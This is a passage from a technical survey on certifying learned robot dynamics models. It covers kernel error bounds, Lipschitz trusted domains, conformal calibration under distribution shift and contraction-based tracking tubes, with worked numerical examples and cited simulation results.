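|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B√(σ²(x) − λ‖w(x)‖²) + β′R‖w(x)‖ + Δ.

The factor β′ comes from an imaginary grid like that of Lederer and colleagues, and Δ covers the gaps between grid points. In the example, the weight is 0.60. On an interval of length 10 with a grid constant of 10⁻⁶, noise contributes about 0.4 instead of 3.0, and the bound falls from 10.9 to 8.3. In simulations with up to three input dimensions, the new bound was tighter than the standard one in every test, by a margin that grew with the number of dimensions.

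The paper also gives two versions of the bound for noise that isn't sub-Gaussian. One allows sub-exponential noise, in which large errors are more common, and the other requires only a limit on the noise variance. In a simulated control task with skewed, sub-exponential noise, the first version let the controller find a provably safe command in 71.6 per cent of the tested states after 1,000 measurements. With the second, it never found one, because that version's factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points instead of the logarithm. Engineers who know less about the noise can still get a valid bound, but it may be too loose to use.

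For noise with a hard limit, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, derive the tightest bound that the assumptions allow. In the simplest version, n measurements have noise of at most E, and the bound is βσ(x) with

β² = B² + nE²/s² − yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y.

Here s² no longer has to match the real noise. Every positive s gives a valid bound, so the engineer can choose the s with the smallest error bound at x. With E = 0.1 in the one-measurement example, s = 0.1 gives an error bound of 1.0 at the measured velocity. As s approaches zero, the bound there falls to 0.1, the noise limit. With several measurements, the tightest bound requires a separate s for each one.

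This bound holds with certainty, even if the noise is biased or one error influences the next, so it could help when the kernel is slightly wrong. Suppose a friction curve with a kink is always within 0.02 of some smooth function with norm at most B. An engineer could add 0.02 to E, apply the bound to the smooth function and add another 0.02 to the result. The engineer would still need to know both the 0.02 and B. Both this bound and those for non-Gaussian noise assume a known kernel and norm, so they don't resolve Fiedler's main objection.

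The tightest bound also takes time to compute. When Lahr and colleagues estimated the unmodelled acceleration of a simulated quadrotor in wind, finding it took 0.66 seconds on average with 100 two-dimensional measurements and 303 seconds with 1,000. Since every value of s gives a valid bound, they could stop a gradient search early. With 1,000 measurements, 100 steps took 5.1 seconds and gave an average score of 0.15, on a scale where 0 is the tightest bound and 1 is the bound without data. An older closed-form bound took 0.05 seconds but had a score of 0.71.

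### The cost of large data sets

Ordinary Gaussian process regression also becomes slow as data accumulates. Solving equations with the n × n matrix K + λI by the standard method takes about n³/3 multiplications, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. A robot that records 100 measurements a second has 100,000 after 17 minutes. The matrix then takes up 80 gigabytes, and the calculation takes a million times as long as with 1,000 measurements.

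One remedy is to use only the measurements near the current state. Lahr and colleagues point out that their bound still holds in this case, whereas the usual probabilistic bounds hold only for data sets that grow. Many other approximations summarise the data or split them among several local models, but Jagdt and colleagues found no existing method of this kind with an error bound that holds at all inputs simultaneously.

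They approximate the kernel with M sine and cosine features at fixed frequencies. Regression then means finding M coefficients, however many measurements there are. The table shows how the main computational requirements grow.

| Operation | Full Gaussian process | M features |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one choice of kernel settings | n³ | M³ |
| Adding one measurement | n² | M² |
| Predicting the mean at one input | n | M |

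To keep the bound valid, Jagdt and colleagues account for the part of the function that the M features can't represent. If that part is at most ε everywhere, the error is at most ε + βσ(x), where β includes an extra term for that part's effect on the training data. They derive ε from B and the weights of the discarded frequencies, so a user can choose a target ε and keep enough frequencies to meet it. The extra term in β is at most √n ε/√λ. With 400 measurements and the settings in their pendulum test, it adds at most 0.2 to a β that already includes B = 20. The term grows with the amount of data, so very large data sets may require more features.

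In that test, a controller explored the motion of a simulated inverted pendulum while keeping it within set limits. The approximate model explored about as well as the full Gaussian process, and its computing time hardly changed with the number of initial measurements. The guarantee held with a probability of at least 90 per cent, because the bound for each of the two state variables was allowed a 5 per cent chance of failure. But Jagdt and colleagues chose B using noise-free samples of the true model error, which aren't available on a real robot. The theorem also assumes that the error repeats periodically outside the region of interest, although they show that the effect of this assumption shrinks rapidly as the period grows beyond the size of the region.

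The pendulum model has only three inputs (angle, angular velocity and torque). A six-joint arm has these three for each joint, or 18 in total, and the number of frequencies grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Keeping only the constant and the lowest frequency for each input, in all combinations, would give 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, features.

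## Bounding the error from test data

Gaussian-process bounds depend on a kernel and a norm that engineers have to assume. Two other methods, Lipschitz bounds and conformal prediction, measure the errors of a finished model. They need only the model's predictions, so they work with any model, including a neural network. Lipschitz bounds cover every state and input in a region, but they require a limit on how quickly the error can change. Conformal prediction doesn't need that limit, but it covers only new motions that arise in the same way as the test motions, which may not be true under a new controller.

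### Distance to the nearest measurement

If a model's error is 0.1 at a recorded state and input, and the error changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, then half a unit away it can't exceed 0.2. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, extend this argument to a whole region D of states and inputs. Everywhere in D, the error is at most

r = Lb + e.

Here e is the largest error at any training point in D, b is the largest distance from any point of D to the nearest training point, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the error. In the one-dimensional example, a straight line approximates a curved function between −1 and 2, with e = 0.1161, b = 0.3633 and L = 0.1919. The bound Lb + e is therefore 0.0697 + 0.1161, or about 0.186. More training points could shrink only Lb, so getting the bound below 0.116 would take a better model.

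L measures the slope of the error. Min and colleagues used the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the true system and the model, which is always at least as large as L and often much larger. If the true function has a slope of 1 and the model has a slope of 0.95, the sum is 1.95, but the slope of the error is only 0.05.

The bound holds only inside D, which Knuth and colleagues call the trusted domain. They build D from balls of radius R around the training points, leaving out points where the model's error is unusually large. To keep the real robot inside D, the planner accepts only predictions at least r inside the boundary, because the real next state can differ from the predicted one by up to r.

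This is easy to check if L is below 1 and R is greater than e/(1 − L). Then r is smaller than R, and any point within R − r of a single training point is far enough inside. With the example's values of e and L and balls of radius 0.4, r is at most 0.19, so a planned point passes if it is within 0.21 of a training point. An L below 1 is realistic for a model that predicts one short time step. The robot and the model start from the same state, so the error and its slope both shrink as the step gets shorter.

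### Estimating the steepest slope

L is unknown for a real robot and has to be estimated from data. The slope of the error between two samples is never more than L, so the largest slope in a dataset is usually an underestimate of L. Knuth and colleagues extrapolate from the observed slopes using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw a batch of random pairs of samples, calculate the slope for each pair and keep the largest, then repeat this to get a collection of maxima.

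For large batches, these maxima approximately follow one of three families of distributions. Distributions in one of these, the reverse Weibull family, have a finite upper endpoint, which here is L. Knuth and colleagues fit such a distribution, check the fit with a statistical test and add an allowance for uncertainty in the fit. In a two-dimensional test, the estimated endpoint was 0.117 and the allowance for 97.5 per cent confidence was 0.0007.

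An estimate of this kind is weaker than a constant known from physics. The theory holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches, and the statistical test can reject a bad fit but can't confirm a good one. The samples can also miss the steep part of the error. Suppose the error rises sharply in one thousandth of the region. A set of 1,000 independent, uniformly distributed samples, the number used for L in the two-dimensional test, would have a 37 per cent chance of containing no point there. L would then be far too low, even though the fitted distribution could look excellent.

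Noise can instead make the estimated slope too large. If noise makes the measured errors of two samples 0.001 apart differ by 0.01, the slope between them is 10. Knuth and colleagues therefore assume that the true dynamics are deterministic.

The controller also needs Lipschitz constants for two parts of the learned model. If each of the three estimates has a 97.5 per cent chance of being high enough, the chance that all three are high enough is about 93 per cent. This probability applies once to the whole set of constants and is not a success rate per motion.

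At each time step, the controller chooses the command that would return the robot to the planned path in one step if the model were exact. The robot then stays within r of the plan, however long the motion lasts. This method requires at least as many inputs as state variables. An arm meets this requirement if its drives accept velocity commands and its state consists only of joint angles. The torque-controlled elbow doesn't, because it has two state variables and only one input.

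| Simulated system | Training samples | Samples for L | Trials | Guaranteed limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor | 9 million | 1 million | 100 | 0.134 | about 0.01 |
| Seven-joint arm | 2,475 | 275 | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Seven-joint arm with a table in the way | 15,266 | 1,696 | 20 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

Every deviation stayed within its limit, though two came close to exceeding it. When the planner ignored the trusted domain, the two-dimensional system strayed from its plans by 8.7 on average. The quadrotor in this test had six inputs for its six state variables, whereas an ordinary quadrotor has four motors. Its nine million training samples also covered a 12-dimensional space of states and inputs. A grid with that many points would have fewer than four per axis. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026),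 in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, identify this need for dense data as the main drawback of trusted domains, since a robot often has to leave the familiar region temporarily.

### Ranking the errors of whole motions

Conformal prediction does not require L, but its guarantee is weaker. It bounds the error for one new motion with a chosen probability, instead of for every state in a region. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) uses the standard version, split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data.

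Engineers first fix the model and the controller. They then run the robot n times from randomly chosen starting states and score each run by the largest model error ‖ε‖ at any moment. To allow a miss rate of α, they use the k-th smallest score as the bound, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 99 runs and a miss rate of 5 per cent, k = 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest score.

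The bound follows from ranking the new motion's score together with the 99 calibration scores, from smallest to largest. If the new motion arises in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore a 95 per cent probability that its rank is 95 or lower, in which case the score is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score.

This argument holds for any type of model and any true dynamics, including a friction curve with a kink, which lies outside the RKHS of a smooth kernel. It requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent motions under one controller, with starting states drawn from one distribution, satisfy this condition.

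The resulting bound holds along a motion, whereas a Gaussian-process bound holds throughout a region. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that this is enough for a Lyapunov or barrier argument, which uses the error only at states the robot visits. Sensors record the robot at intervals Δt, but the score has to include the moments in between, so they add Δt times a limit on how quickly the error can change along a motion. The bound therefore depends on a Lipschitz constant again, although at 100 readings a second it includes only a hundredth of that constant. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that the calibration measurements are free of noise.

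### How many motions a guarantee needs

The rank k can't exceed the number of calibration motions. If it does, the method returns an infinite bound. This gives a minimum of

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A miss rate of 5 per cent requires at least 19 calibration motions, and with 19 the bound is the largest of their scores. A rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99. If each motion lasts ten seconds, a rate of one violation per million hours would require about 360 million calibration motions, or 114 years of continuous operation.

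Engineers can also calibrate single time steps, but the miss rates then add up over a motion, as in the main theorem of Srinivasan and colleagues. To keep the total for 100 steps at 5 per cent, each step may have a miss rate of only 0.05 per cent, which takes at least 1,999 one-step samples. Nineteen whole motions contain about as much data, 1,900 steps. But one-step samples from random states may not resemble the states that the robot reaches at a given step of a motion, and samples from the same motion aren't independent. Scoring whole motions avoids both problems. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) also uses whole motions to bound the closed-loop tracking error of a controller with learned coordinates, and it includes hardware tests.

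The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new motions. Once engineers have collected one set of 99 motions, the true miss rate of their bound is fixed but unknown. According to Hsu and Tsukamoto, this rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. For continuous scores, this implies that about 44 per cent of calibration sets produce a bound that misses more than 5 per cent of new motions, and 2.5 per cent produce one that misses more than 10 per cent.

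Engineers who want more assurance about their own set can choose a higher rank. If they use the largest score from 59 motions as the bound, they can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most 5 per cent, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a simpler formula, n > ln(1/δ)/(2α²), where 1 − δ is the confidence. With this formula, the same guarantee requires 600 motions, about ten times as many.

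A single error bound is crude for a model that is accurate in some states and poor in others. Srinivasan and colleagues train a second network to predict the size and direction of the error at each state and input, and use conformal prediction only to scale its output. If this network predicts typical errors of 0.1 at low speed and 0.5 at high speed, and the calibrated factor is 2.4, the bounds are 0.24 and 1.2. The guarantee holds even if the second network is inaccurate, but the miss rate is still an average over all motions. If one motion in twenty involves a joint reversal, a bound with a 5 per cent miss rate could fail at every reversal.

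### A bound that changes the controller

Hsu and Tsukamoto use the calibrated bound as the margin in a Lyapunov or barrier condition, and test the resulting controllers on four simulated problems. Their theorem assumes that the new controller's scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores, but it does not require every motion to use the same controller. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), whose method plans from camera images, also assumes that closed-loop errors are exchangeable with calibration errors.

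Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain why this assumption usually fails. The margin determines the controller, the controller determines the motions, and the motions determine the errors from which engineers calculate the margin. Using a new margin therefore changes the distribution of errors, and the margin was valid only for the old distribution.

Their example with the model ẋ = u and the true system ẋ = −(1 + x)u, in which a margin of 1.34 made safe motions unsafe, can be worked out exactly. The starting states are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the calibration controller u = −0.3, x grows and stays in the safe set x ≥ 0:

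x(t) = (1 + x(0))e^(0.3t) − 1.

The size of the model error is 0.3(2 + x), which is largest at the end of the two-second motion. The score is therefore

s = 0.3(1 + (1 + x(0))e^0.6).

The score rises from 0.85 for a start at 0 to 1.39 for a start at 1, and is spread evenly between these values. For a miss rate of 10 per cent, the bound is 1.34, the score for x(0) = 0.9. Calibration would approach this value with unlimited data, so the failure that follows is not due to a small sample.

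With this margin and γ = 0.5, the new controller applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x for x between 0 and 1, the permitted command closest to the old one. The model error is now (2 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x). Its largest value on every deployed motion is between 2.68 and 2.73, and no calibration score was close to that range. The true system moves towards the boundary at speed (1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x). Even a motion that starts at x = 1, as far from the boundary as possible, leaves the safe set after 0.63 seconds.

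Remeasuring the error under the new controller doesn't help. The resulting margin of 2.73 makes the controller push harder in the wrong direction, which produces an error of at least 5.47. For any margin r, the error at the boundary is 2r, so no positive margin is large enough.

### Allowing for a known amount of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the calibration data and the data met in use. Engineers can allow for it if they know how large it can be. For example, if new conditions change the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, calibrating for a miss rate of 2 per cent guarantees a miss rate of at most 5 per cent in use. This takes at least 49 calibration motions, instead of the 19 needed without shift. If the change could be 5 points or more, no amount of calibration data would be enough to guarantee a 5 per cent miss rate.

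Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (*When Environments Shift*, 2026) apply a more refined version to vehicles and pedestrians whose behaviour changes with conditions such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce synthetic calibration data for the current conditions, then enlarge the bound to cover the remaining difference between synthetic and real data. The guarantee depends on that difference staying within a stated limit. They reject adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the bound as new errors arrive, because it controls only an average over time.

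Srinivasan and colleagues give calibration samples less weight the farther they are from the planned state and input. The minimum sample size then applies to the total weight, so a miss rate of 5 per cent at one step requires weights that add up to at least 19. Far from the data, the bound becomes infinite, which is a sensible warning. The guaranteed coverage is also reduced by a term that measures how much the errors at the calibration points differ in distribution from those at the planned state. Calculating this term would require knowing errors that nobody has measured.

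Neither approach helps in the worked example. The scores before and after the change of controller have no values in common, so the shift is as large as possible.

### Changing the controller in small steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit the shift by limiting how much the controller changes between episodes. In each episode, they run the current controller, which has margin r_j, about 200 or 300 times and calculate a bound q_j that is valid for that controller. They then need a margin for the next controller before running it.

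Their analysis provides a number κ such that changing the margin from r_j to r changes the largest error on any motion by at most κ|r − r_j|. A margin is therefore large enough for the controller that it produces if

r ≥ q_j + κ|r − r_j|.

They choose the smallest r that satisfies this inequality. If the measured bound is below the current margin, the new margin is

r = (q_j + κr_j) / (1 + κ),

which lies between the two. If the measured bound is above the current margin, the new one is

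r = (q_j − κr_j) / (1 − κ),

which is higher than the measured bound and exists only for κ < 1. With κ = 0.5, a margin of 1 and a measured bound of 1.2, the next margin is 1.4. The extra 0.2 covers the additional error that the change from 1 to 1.4 might cause.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rule in a method for avoiding other moving agents, where r is the distance by which another agent may depart from its predicted path. In one simulation with six quadcopters, the initial distance was 8 metres and the first measured bound was 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the next distance was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres, and after four more updates it was 1.02 metres. In another simulation, a car drove near a pedestrian who reacted to it. With the rule, the pedestrian stayed within r of the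 predicted path at the required rate throughout, but almost never did so in the early episodes when the planner set r to each newly measured bound.

For learned dynamics, the theorem guarantees for each updated controller, with confidence 1 − δ, that at least a share 1 − α of its motions stay within the margin and are therefore safe. This confidence applies to each update separately, not to a whole series of updates. With δ = 0.05 and 19 updates, adding up the failure probabilities leaves only 5 per cent confidence that all 19 margins are valid.

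The proof also assumes that every episode draws its starting states from the same distribution. The true dynamics, the model and the controller must all have known Lipschitz constants on a region that contains every motion under every margin the method might choose. This rules out friction that jumps when a joint reverses. The controller's command must also change gradually as the margin changes. Finally, somebody has to run the first controller hundreds of times, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this controller is safe.

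The worked example does not meet these conditions. Raising the margin by 0.1 raises the error at the boundary by 0.2, so κ is at least 2. The measured bound is always above the current margin, so with κ above 1, no new margin satisfies the inequality.

### Three simulated tests

On the inverted pendulum, repeated updates gave almost the same margin as calibrating once (0.5282 against 0.5271), and both controllers stabilised the pendulum in every test. Without a margin, only 36 per cent of the motions met the stability condition. Hsu and Tsukamoto had used the same pendulum to demonstrate calibrating once, so it was a favourable case for that method.

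The second test was a maze of 17 round obstacles. The model assumed that the robot moves exactly as commanded, but near an obstacle the true dynamics turned the motion by up to 32 degrees. The target was for at least 90 per cent of motions to stay within the error bound. The table shows the results after 20 episodes.

| Method | Final margin | Motions within the error bound | Safe motions |
|---|---|---|---|
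| No margin | 0 | not reported | 26.2% |
| Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Adopt each measured bound | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Update rule with κ = 0.3 | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Increasing the margin by 6 per cent raised the share of motions within the bound from 67 to almost 100 per cent. The maze results therefore show that the two simpler methods can lose their guarantee, but neither caused a collision, and only the controller without a margin collided. A barrier margin assumes that the whole error points straight at the obstacle, and an error that turns the motion sideways does less harm. The update rule used 4,000 calibration motions of 12 seconds each, which would take a single real robot more than 13 hours.

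In the third test, a simulated quadcopter had to fly between large columns. A larger margin increased the model error, because the quadcopter kept braking sharply where the barrier condition blocked its way, and the model ignored damping. With an initial margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to fly around the whole course. Calibrating once lowered the margin to 0.671, which was still large enough that the quadcopter got stuck. Repeated updates lowered the margin enough for it to fly through consistently while keeping the required distance from the columns. In this test, the repair mainly improved performance.

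### How κ grows with the length of a motion

κ is the product of two sensitivities. One is the change in the command per unit change in the margin. The other, β, is the change in a motion's largest error per unit change in the command. A different command affects the error at once, and it also sends the robot into different states, where the controller reacts differently and the two motions drift further apart. The worst-case formula for β therefore grows exponentially with the duration T.

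For example, suppose that the true dynamics and the controller all have Lipschitz constants of 1, that the model error has Lipschitz constants of only 0.1 in both state and input, and that the command changes one for one with the margin. The formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues then reduces to

κ = 0.1e^(2T).

κ is 0.74 for a one-second motion, 5.5 for two seconds and about 2,200 for five. The rule for raising the margin requires κ < 1, which holds only for motions up to 1.15 seconds. The proof that the margins settle near a fixed value requires κ < 1/3, which holds only up to 0.6 seconds.

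The motions in their tests lasted 5, 12 and 7 seconds, with κ set to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. Only the maze met the condition for convergence, and its κ can't have come from the worst-case formula. The controller steers towards the goal with a gain of 0.6 per second. Over 12 seconds, this contributes a factor of e^7.2, or about 1,300, to the formula and makes κ far greater than 1. The guarantee in the maze therefore depends on the real sensitivity being much lower than the formula's worst case.

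Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β from calibration data when the formula is too conservative, though this lowers the overall confidence. Such an estimate has the same weakness as an estimated Lipschitz constant, since the data may not include the motions most sensitive to a change of command. Dividing a long motion into one-second pieces would keep κ small, but each piece would start where the previous one ended, so the starting states would also depend on the controller. The proof requires them to come from a fixed distribution.

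## Carrying an error bound over a whole motion

An error bound usually limits a model's error at one instant or over one short time step, but a planner needs a bound on how far the robot could be from its predicted position several seconds later. This distance depends partly on the size of the model's error, but much more on whether motions that start close together spread apart or converge.

### How a small error grows

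Suppose that the robot and the model start in the same state and receive the same commands, with no feedback. The real motion follows dx/dt = f(x, u) and the predicted one follows dx̂/dt = f̂(x̂, u). Let z be the distance between x and x̂, and let ε now be a number that the size of the model error never exceeds. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) splits the difference between the two velocities into two parts:

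f(x, u) − f̂(x̂, u) = [f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)] + [f̂(x, u) − f̂(x̂, u)].

The first bracket is the model error at the real state, so its size is at most ε. The second compares the model's predictions at two states a distance z apart, so its size is at most Lz, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. The gap therefore obeys

dz/dt ≤ ε + Lz.

By a standard result called Grönwall's inequality, z can't exceed the solution of the equation dz/dt = ε + Lz. For a gap that starts at zero, this gives

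z(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

With ε = 0.05 radians per second and L = 2 per second, the bound on the gap is 0.16 radians after one second and 10 radians after three, which is more than one and a half full turns of the joint. The gap can equal the bound at every moment, for example when the model is ẋ = 2x, the true system is ẋ = 2x + 0.05, and both start at zero.

The derivation is valid only if the error bound holds along the real motion, which is not known in advance. The difference can also be split so that the derivation uses errors along the predicted motion, but L is then the Lipschitz constant of the true system, which is also unknown.

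*Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) proves an error bound for models that predict one time step at a time. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε. The bound grows exponentially with the number of steps if L is above 1 and linearly if L equals 1. If L is below 1, it levels off at ε/(1 − L).

A more accurate model extends the guarantee only a little. If the joint can tolerate a gap of 0.1 radians, the bound with ε = 0.05 is useful for 0.8 seconds. Making the model ten times as accurate extends this to 1.9 seconds, and a hundred times as accurate, to 3 seconds. A ten-second guarantee would require an ε of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Errors in the measured starting state also grow, by a factor of e^(Lt), so a sensor error of 0.001 radians can become 0.4 radians after three seconds.

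*Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability* (2021) derives the same kind of bound for a robot with a learned controller and concludes that the bound is "no longer useful for large t". Knuth and colleagues object to planning with Gaussian processes for a similar reason, that the predicted uncertainty grows without limit over long horizons unless a known feedback controller is available.

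The prediction error may be much smaller than its bound. The systems ẋ = 2x and ẋ = −2x have the same Lipschitz constant, because it measures how strongly the velocity depends on the state and ignores the direction. They therefore get the same exponential bound. But neighbouring motions separate in the first system and converge in the second, where a velocity error of 0.05 never produces a gap larger than 0.025.

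### Contraction and its metric

Feedback can turn a system of the first kind into one of the second. The controller compares the real state with the planned one and corrects the difference. If these corrections shrink the gap at a rate λ while the model error widens it by at most ε, then

dz/dt ≤ ε − λz,

and therefore

z(t) ≤ z(0)e^(−λt) + (ε/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

With λ = 2 and ε = 0.05, a gap that starts at zero stays within 0.025 radians however long the motion lasts. A gap that starts at 0.1 radians is at most 0.035 radians after one second. The same calculation gave a bound of 0.25 radians on the elbow's distance from its target when the error was ten times as large.

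A system is contracting if any two of its motions approach each other at a known rate. Contraction suits a robot that has to follow many different plans because it concerns pairs of motions, whereas a Lyapunov function usually proves convergence to one target state. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes contraction as a Lyapunov condition applied to the difference between two motions.

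Ordinary distance is often the wrong way to measure that difference. Suppose that a controller makes the elbow's angle error e₁ and velocity error e₂ follow

ė₁ = e₂, ė₂ = −2e₁ − 3e₂.

Both errors die out. But a joint that is 1 radian off and has no velocity error must first pick up speed to return, and this briefly increases √(e₁² + e₂²). Other combinations behave better: 2e₁ + e₂ shrinks at rate 1 and e₁ + e₂ shrinks at rate 2. The length

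√((2e₁ + e₂)² + (e₁ + e₂)²)

therefore shrinks at a rate of at least 1 from any start.

A contraction metric generalises this choice of length. It is a matrix M(x), which may vary from state to state, and it gives a small displacement δ the length √(δᵀMδ). The distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed-loop velocity with respect to the state, and let Ṁ be the rate at which M changes along the motion. The system contracts at rate λ if, at every state in a region,

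MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2λM

has no positive eigenvalue. This means that every small displacement shrinks at a rate of at least λ. Adding up the small displacements along the shortest path between two motions shows that the distance between them shrinks at that rate too, provided that the path stays inside the region.

Converting the result back to ordinary distance multiplies the limit ε/λ by √(m₂/m₁), where m₁ and m₂ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M over the region. In the elbow example this factor is 6.9, so an error of 0.05 gives a tube of radius 0.34 instead of 0.05. Finding a metric can be as hard as finding a Lyapunov function.

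In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a neural-network controller and a metric together for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables and known dynamics. Training took just under 11 minutes. They proved contraction over a whole region by propagating bounds through the networks instead of checking sample points. To follow a plan, the controller evaluates its network at the real and planned states and adds the difference between the outputs to the planned command, so each correction takes two network evaluations.

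The certified rate is only 0.1 per second, and the eigenvalues of the metric may differ by a factor of up to 50. With these values, a model error of 0.05 would give a tube with a radius of up to 3.5, but the region allows only 0.39 radians of roll or pitch. To fit such a tube around level flight, the error would have to be below about 0.0055. The proof also does not show that the quadrotor stays within the region or its motor limits. In simulation, some motions left the region and the controller brought them back, but the theorem does not cover such motions.

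### Who supplies the contraction

Engineers can check the contraction condition for their model but not for the true system, whose derivatives they don't know. Checking the model can be enough, because the plan is a motion of the model and the real motion follows the same equation with the model error added. If the model and controller contract at rate λ and the error is at most ε at every state and command the robot encounters, the distance between the real motion and the plan is at most ε/λ times the metric's conversion factor. This bound does not guarantee that two real motions converge to each other.

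The argument needs a larger margin if the error bound grows with distance from the plan. Suppose that ordinary distance is a valid metric and the error at a distance z from the plan is at most ε + az. Then

dz/dt ≤ ε − (λ − a)z.

With λ = 2, ε = 0.05 and a = 0.5, the gap stays below 0.033. If a is 2 or more, the argument gives no bound that holds for all time. Strong feedback can make this worse, because a large correction may push the command outside the range in which the model is accurate.

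### Chou's planner

Chou and colleagues build this calculation into a planner for learned models. They train a neural network to predict the state's rate of change. The loss penalises both the error at the training points and the steepest slope of the error between them, since both widen the tube. They then fix the model and train a contraction metric and, where necessary, a controller. They found that training everything together could produce a valid metric for an inaccurate model.

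Their error bound applies the distance argument of Knuth and colleagues separately at each state and command, using whichever training point gives the lowest limit, and holds only in a trusted domain. Because this bound grows with distance from the plan, the rate of contraction left for the tube is

λ − L√(m₂/m₁)(1 + k),

where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the error and k is the largest correction to the command per unit of tracking error.

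The planner builds a tree of possible motions. It picks a state already in the tree and uses the model to predict the result of applying a random command for a random time. It then calculates how the tube grows along this branch, starting from its radius at the chosen state. It keeps the branch only if the whole tube avoids obstacles and every command the feedback might produce stays inside the trusted domain. Branches through states where the model fits well have thinner tubes and pass these checks more often, so the search favours them.

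Chou and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on a car with four state variables, a planar quadrotor with six and a rope with 22. Each system had only two control inputs, whereas the earlier planner of Knuth and colleagues needed at least as many inputs as state variables. The car's model used 50,000 training points, the quadrotor's used 245,000, and the rope's used 41,000 from three demonstrations and perturbations around them. Planning took an average of six minutes for the car, one for the quadrotor and nine for the rope, which is too slow for replanning during a motion.

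Only the full method, with the distance-based bound and the trusted domain, kept the real motion inside its tube in every trial on all three systems. The table shows how far from the goal the robot ended with each method, on average and in the worst trial.

| Error bound | Must stay in trusted domain? | Car | Quadrotor | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | Yes | 0.009 (worst 0.023) | 0.006 (worst 0.087) | 0.013 (worst 0.035) |
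| Average error | Yes | 0.023 (worst 0.078) | 0.010 (worst 0.074) | 42 (worst 380) |
| Largest error | Yes | 0.019 (worst 0.062); no plan in 19 of 50 trials | No plan in any trial | 22 (worst 193) |
| Largest error | No | 1.19 (worst 7.43) | 0.84 (worst 9.10) | 236 (worst 332) |
| Distance-based | No | 2.25 (worst 58.3) | 1.84 (worst 6.99) | 36 (worst 148) |

On the quadrotor, using the average error gave almost the same accuracy as the full method, with a slightly better worst case, but the quadrotor sometimes left the tube built from the average error. A robot can follow its plan well in tests even when its tube is invalid, so engineers need to check the tube separately. Small errors had severe consequences on the rope, because once it left the trusted domain, the learned controller applied large commands to bring it back and made it unstable. With the largest training error and no trusted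 domain, the real motion left its tube in 48 of 50 car trials, 32 of 65 quadrotor trials and all 10 rope trials.

With the published constants, allowing for the error removes most of the car's contraction and all of the quadrotor's. Both have a λ of 0.09, but the remaining rate is about 0.03 for the car and about −0.06 for the quadrotor. At that negative rate, the tube's radius doubles roughly every 11 seconds even without further error. The method still works because the plans are short, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that a negative rate limits the planner to short horizons.

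The guarantee also relies on statistical estimates of the constants and of the contraction condition. Each estimate has a 97.5 per cent chance of being on the safe side. The guarantee for the car uses five estimates, and Chou and colleagues multiply their probabilities to get about 88 per cent for the whole guarantee. They also assume that the training data has no noise.

### Motions of the real robot that converge

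Some tasks require repeatability as well as accuracy, so a robot that starts the same job from slightly different positions should end up moving in the same way each time. This requires contraction of the true closed loop. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, 2026) proves this contraction for systems modelled with a Gaussian process. Incremental input-to-state stability means that the distance between two motions is at most a term that decays over time plus a term that grows with the difference between their inputs.

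An earlier design bounded the model error at each of the two states separately. If each error is at most 0.05, their difference could be 0.1, so with a contraction rate of 2 the proof could not rule out a permanent gap of 0.05, even between motions with identical inputs. Sangeerth and colleagues bound the difference directly by L_e times the distance between the states, so it vanishes as the motions meet. They get L_e from the same Gaussian process, which also provides a standard deviation for the slope of the unknown function. Multiplying this by the usual factor β bounds the error's slope without further reducing the probability that the guarantee holds.

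The controller's gain must exceed a threshold that depends on L_e and on a change of coordinates. This change moves the boundary of the safe set to infinity, so a motion that stays bounded in the new coordinates never leaves the set. In a simulated van der Pol oscillator with 1,500 noisy measurements, the gain was 2 and the guaranteed contraction rate was 0.55. In a simulated predator–prey system, the gain was 1.5 and the rate was 1.10. The guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.8 per cent. The complete design for the oscillator took 19 seconds, compared with 21 minutes for a neural-network controller whose stability conditions failed at about a third of the test samples.

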